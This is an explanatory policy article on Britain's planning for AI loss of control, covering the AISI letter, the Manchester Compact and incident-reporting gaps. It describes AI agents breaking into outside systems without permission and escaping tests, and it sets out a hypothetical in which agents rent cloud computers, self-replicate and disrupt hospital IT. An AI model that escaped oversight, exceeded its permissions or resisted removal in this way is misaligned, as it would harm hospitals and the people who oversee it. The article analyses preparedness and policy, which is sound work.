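The work on agent incidents is the closest Britain has come to publicly committing to plan for loss of control. It is also the measure outsiders will find hardest to check, because officials said they were looking at how to respond but did not promise to publish a plan or rehearse one. The vaguer promises of 2021 were hard to check for the same reason.

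The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October, sets rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. They would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours and could face larger fines for poor security. Ministers had not yet said what they might add on loss of control.

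Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies AI and society, told ITPro that the package contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also warned that incident reporting might apply only to the victims of an attack.

Her second point matters a great deal for loss of control. If an agent escaped from a company's test and disrupted a hospital, the hospital might have to report it within a day, but would know only that its systems were failing. The company would hold the logs showing which model was involved, what its testers had told it to do and how many copies were running, but it would have no duty to tell anyone in Britain.

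Reporting of near misses has a similar gap. A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but did not, such as an AI agent that escapes its test environment but affects nobody outside it. Most near misses will happen inside AI companies, where a hospital or water company would never see them, so a reporting scheme that left out developers would miss most of them.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

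On 29 November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. The next day, Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. One of its members, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, published a transcript.

The letter began with a claim about the present. According to Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, it said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". (Some news reports have "an accelerating development", which would mean only that the practice was spreading.)

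AISI then turned to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. It called it "highly uncertain" how far the current trend would go, including whether AI could ever do this without people. According to LBC, the directors thought that AI, on its present path, might improve faster than people's ability to supervise it, but stressed that they were very unsure.

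AISI was more definite about the weakness of current safety methods. Head Topics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary of press coverage, says the letter reported significant limits in today's tests and no reliable evidence that they would work for much more capable systems. It also reports AISI's view that no known method can fully ensure that models act as their developers intend. The summary is second-hand and translated, so it is weak evidence of the letter's exact wording, but its points agree with what AISI had already published about its own tests.

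Burnham described the danger more strongly than the passages he read out did. According to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, he told MPs that AI self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", and he said the world was at a "tipping point". The passages gave no date or probability, so the letter's writers could agree that such self-improvement was closer and still doubt that it would arrive.

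They have good reasons for doubt. If AI instantly did 80% of the work of building a new model, and people did the other 20% at their old speed, development would be five times faster. At 95%, it would be 20 times faster. These are large gains, but people would still limit the speed and could still notice a problem and stop. That limit disappears only when AI can do all of the work, and the last few per cent may be the hardest to automate.

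Anthropic said in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company's own models made those ratings. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, and newer models may do better, but the results suggest that good judgement about research is harder to automate than programming.

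There is a case for preparing now even if full self-improvement is not close, because a fivefold speed-up in AI development with people still involved would leave testers and regulators much less time to study each model.

### The statement of 30 November

Burnham used the committee hearing to propose an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to sign during Britain's presidency. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for it:

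- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Taken literally, the first guardrail requires something that AISI thinks nobody can yet guarantee, so making it a condition for release would block every model. It could work as a research aim, or as a rule that developers must keep a reliable way to shut a model down. The fourth guardrail is so broad that almost every government could sign it without changing anything.

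The middle two are much more practical, because it is clear whether a company has reported an incident on time. Britain could require both without waiting for the G20. Doing so might also help Burnham's negotiators, who will otherwise ask other countries to accept duties that British law does not impose.

The leaders' summit is due on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. If the rate AISI measured in February continued, models would by then be able to complete cyber tasks almost six times as long. CNA reports that Burnham accepted that the world needed to move faster than the summit's timetable. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

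The plan also needs the cooperation of the United States, whose president has dismissed international guardrails, and of China. In December the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, argued for working with Beijing even though it was a security risk. Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia jelentette veszély valós* (2026) reports her view that no country can make AI safe alone, because a model released in one country can be a danger in all the others. She also wanted independent evaluators to see new models before release.

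Much of the rest of Burnham's statement concerned hackers. He ordered an investigation into the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC. The increase may partly reflect greater awareness, since victims must suspect that AI was involved before they report it. An attacker using AI tools is also a different problem from an AI system that nobody is directing. Investigators had not established who was responsible for the attack on the department.

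The statement said that the Budget had allocated another £500m to testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. A further £200m had come from the last Spending Review. The Prime Minister's Office did not break down the £500m by purpose, but the Budget announcements included £120m for AISI and £40m for the National Agentic Security Unit, which is to investigate incidents involving AI agents. If both sums are part of the £500m, they make up 32% of it and leave £340m for everything else.

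Even the £160m is only partly for loss of control, because AISI also works on misuse. It would be misleading to describe the whole £500m as spending on catastrophic AI risk. Much of it will probably pay for defences Britain would need anyway, which makes the spending easier to justify to a sceptic.

### Who is in charge

Burnham created a Cabinet post for AI and gave it to Narayan. LBC reports that he told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to create the post and was now extremely relieved that he had. On 30 November he also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee is meant to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage its dangers, so it will face the same conflict between growth and safety as earlier strategies.

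Responsibility below the Cabinet is less clear. The Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade jointly published *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The announcement of the measures the same day listed the Cabinet Office, AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, leads the cyber defence programme, and a Prime Minister's AI Taskforce leads wider work. At the end of November, AISI's website still described it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

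That department had kept the AI risk register that included loss of control. It had also set up a Central AI Risk Function to help other departments reduce AI risks, according to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It is unclear which minister is now responsible for either. A Cabinet committee can settle disputes between departments, but someone still has to write and update the plan.

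### What a plan would have to settle

The plan needs to cover emergencies like this hypothetical one. At 8pm on a Friday, ten AI agents escape from a test at an American company. They rent cloud computers, some of them in a British data centre, and start to disrupt a firm that runs IT for several hospitals. The agents copy themselves, doubling in number every three hours, so there would be 40 by 2am, 160 by 8am and 2,560 by 8pm on Saturday, unless they ran out of money or computers first.

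**Detection.** Somebody has to notice the agents and recognise them as AI. AISI staff contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it, which is encouraging, but they were watching their own test on their own computers. In the example, the developer, the data centre and the hospitals' IT firm would each see part of the problem. The bill's 24-hour deadline would allow the IT firm to report when there were already thousands of copies. Britain has a cyber security centre to receive the report, and the new unit may eventually help to interpret it, but Britain does not require the developer to warn anyone.

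**Declaring an incident.** An official must then decide, on poor evidence, whether to treat this as an emergency. Suppose disconnecting part of the data centre for a day would cost £50m, and doing so tonight would prevent £2bn of damage if the threat were real. Disconnecting it would be worthwhile if the chance of a real threat were above 2.5% (£50m ÷ £2bn). If the chance were exactly 2.5%, 39 out of 40 alarms would be false. Few officials would want to answer for that many false alarms, so ministers should agree the threshold beforehand and protect the person who applies it. Ministers have not said publicly who that person would be.

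Some of the legal powers needed to disconnect AI systems already exist or are planned. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers direct regulated organisations to take steps such as isolating a high-risk system when national security is at stake. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and the need is urgent. The Act was not written with AI in mind, and officials would lose hours drafting regulations if they had none ready. Neither law would let a British minister switch off computers in California. Ministers could at least publish a legal opinion on which machines they can already order a company to disconnect, so that data centres know what to expect in an emergency.

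Outside Britain, the government would depend on the cooperation of developers and allies. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday before his statement and planned to call OpenAI's in the following days. Such calls are fine for discussing policy, but an emergency would need engineers at each company who could be reached at any hour and had authority to stop a model. AISI works with the companies' technical staff, and in 2026 it made agreements with Australia's institute and the German government. These relationships are useful, but they don't include a promise to share logs within an hour.

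The UK's preparations are vulnerable because companies and foreign governments can withdraw their help. When the White House cut off AISI's access to new American models in September, British responders might have had to deal with a system that none of their experts had tested. A minimum agreement would provide for help in emergencies even when normal access was suspended, including telling Britain which copies of the model were running on British computers.

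In November, officials took some Department for Work and Pensions services offline as a precaution. Benefit payments continued, and officials found no evidence that anyone had taken personal data. Planning to recover from this kind of disruption would also help with escaped AI agents. On 2 December, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

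Recovery from a loss of control has two extra difficulties. Officials would need a way to tell when every copy of the model was gone, since a single remaining copy could start multiplying again. At the same doubling rate, it would become 256 copies in a day. Officials would also need defences that did not rely on the model they were trying to shut down. The government is putting frontier AI into its own cyber defences, which is sensible while the models work, but each department will need a fallback in case it has to disconnect one.

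No published document brings these pieces together. The government's next cyber plan, due on 9 December, may fill some gaps. Officials may also have private plans, and they have good reasons to keep some details secret. But those plans are of little use to hospital managers or data centre operators who haven't been shown their part in them.

### The law that has not arrived

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In January 2025 the government said it would soon consult on its proposals and give AISI a basis in law, the Society for Computers & Law reported. By December 2025 it had not introduced a bill, which LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) blamed on competing priorities. The government's September 2026 update on AI listed no frontier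 AI bill.

That same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. More than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked for a ban on developing superintelligence, as the MP Alex Sobel had proposed. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). In October, the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

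Ministers have some excuse for the delay. The human rights committee and Sobel want very different laws, and a broad bill could take years to pass while the technology changes. Narayan said at Imperial College that laws are not enough. He gave the example of early factory laws, which did little to protect children in mills because nobody enforced them. The government appointed inspectors in 1833, but only four at first, for thousands of mills.

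The factory inspectorate is a good example, but it also counts against the government's present position. Britain already had factory laws in 1833 and needed inspectors to enforce them, whereas AISI has the experts but no such laws to enforce.

The drawback of relying on goodwill was already visible by the time of Burnham's speech. In the autumn, he faced questions in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, argued that Britain should make transparency a condition of operating in the country. That would give ministers some leverage, but they would have to be willing to lose access to a popular model if its developer refused, so it makes sense to begin with duties that companies can meet cheaply.

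A short law could require developers whose models are available in Britain to report serious incidents and near misses, and to keep an emergency contact. The case for these duties doesn't depend on a forecast about superintelligence, and they would also help with the ordinary hacking that ministers already call inevitable. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed laws on risk assessment, auditing and independent evaluation, so at least one large developer would find it hard to object in principle.

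Some critics think Burnham acted too late. *The Week* quotes Tom Ough of UnHerd, who credits Burnham with changing his mind but writes that "it reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long". However, Burnham had been in office only since July, and the missing bill was already more than a year old by then.

### Whether "low-probability" still describes the official view

Officials now talk about several different events, and the old label fits some of them better than others.

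| Event | What officials say | Does "low-probability" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents break into outside systems without permission | It happened more than once in 2026 | No |
| Someone or something breaches Britain's cyber defences | "Likely, if not inevitable" | No |
| AI advances faster than people can control it | AISI believes it could happen, but is "highly uncertain" | Officials no longer call it unlikely |
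| Loss of control kills a large number of people | They have published no estimate | Nobody knows |

The third row has changed most. In 2023 government scientists reported that many experts thought an existential threat from uncontrolled AI was very unlikely. A House of Lords Library briefing that drew on AISI's December 2025 report still said experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control. Less than a year later, AISI warned the Prime Minister that its methods might not keep up, and the head of MI6 described recursive self-improvement as imminent.

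Her description goes further than that of AISI, the body with the technical evidence. AISI's letter supports replacing "unlikely" with "of unknown likelihood", but not with "likely". It also supports saying that the risk may arise in the next few years, and a near-term risk is a stronger reason to prepare than a distant one with the same odds.

The incidents of 2026 show that agents will sometimes act outside their permissions and that developers can be slow to notice. They provide much less evidence about whether agents could resist a determined effort to remove them, which a catastrophe would probably require, so the fourth row remains unsettled. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC that he expected a large number of hacking incidents in 2027, some possibly involving AI programs that copy themselves. If he is right, officials will soon have better evidence about whether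 agents can resist removal.

The national risk register does not yet reflect the change in language, as it has no published score for a sudden loss of control. To a hospital's emergency planner, a missing entry looks the same as a judgement that the danger is negligible.
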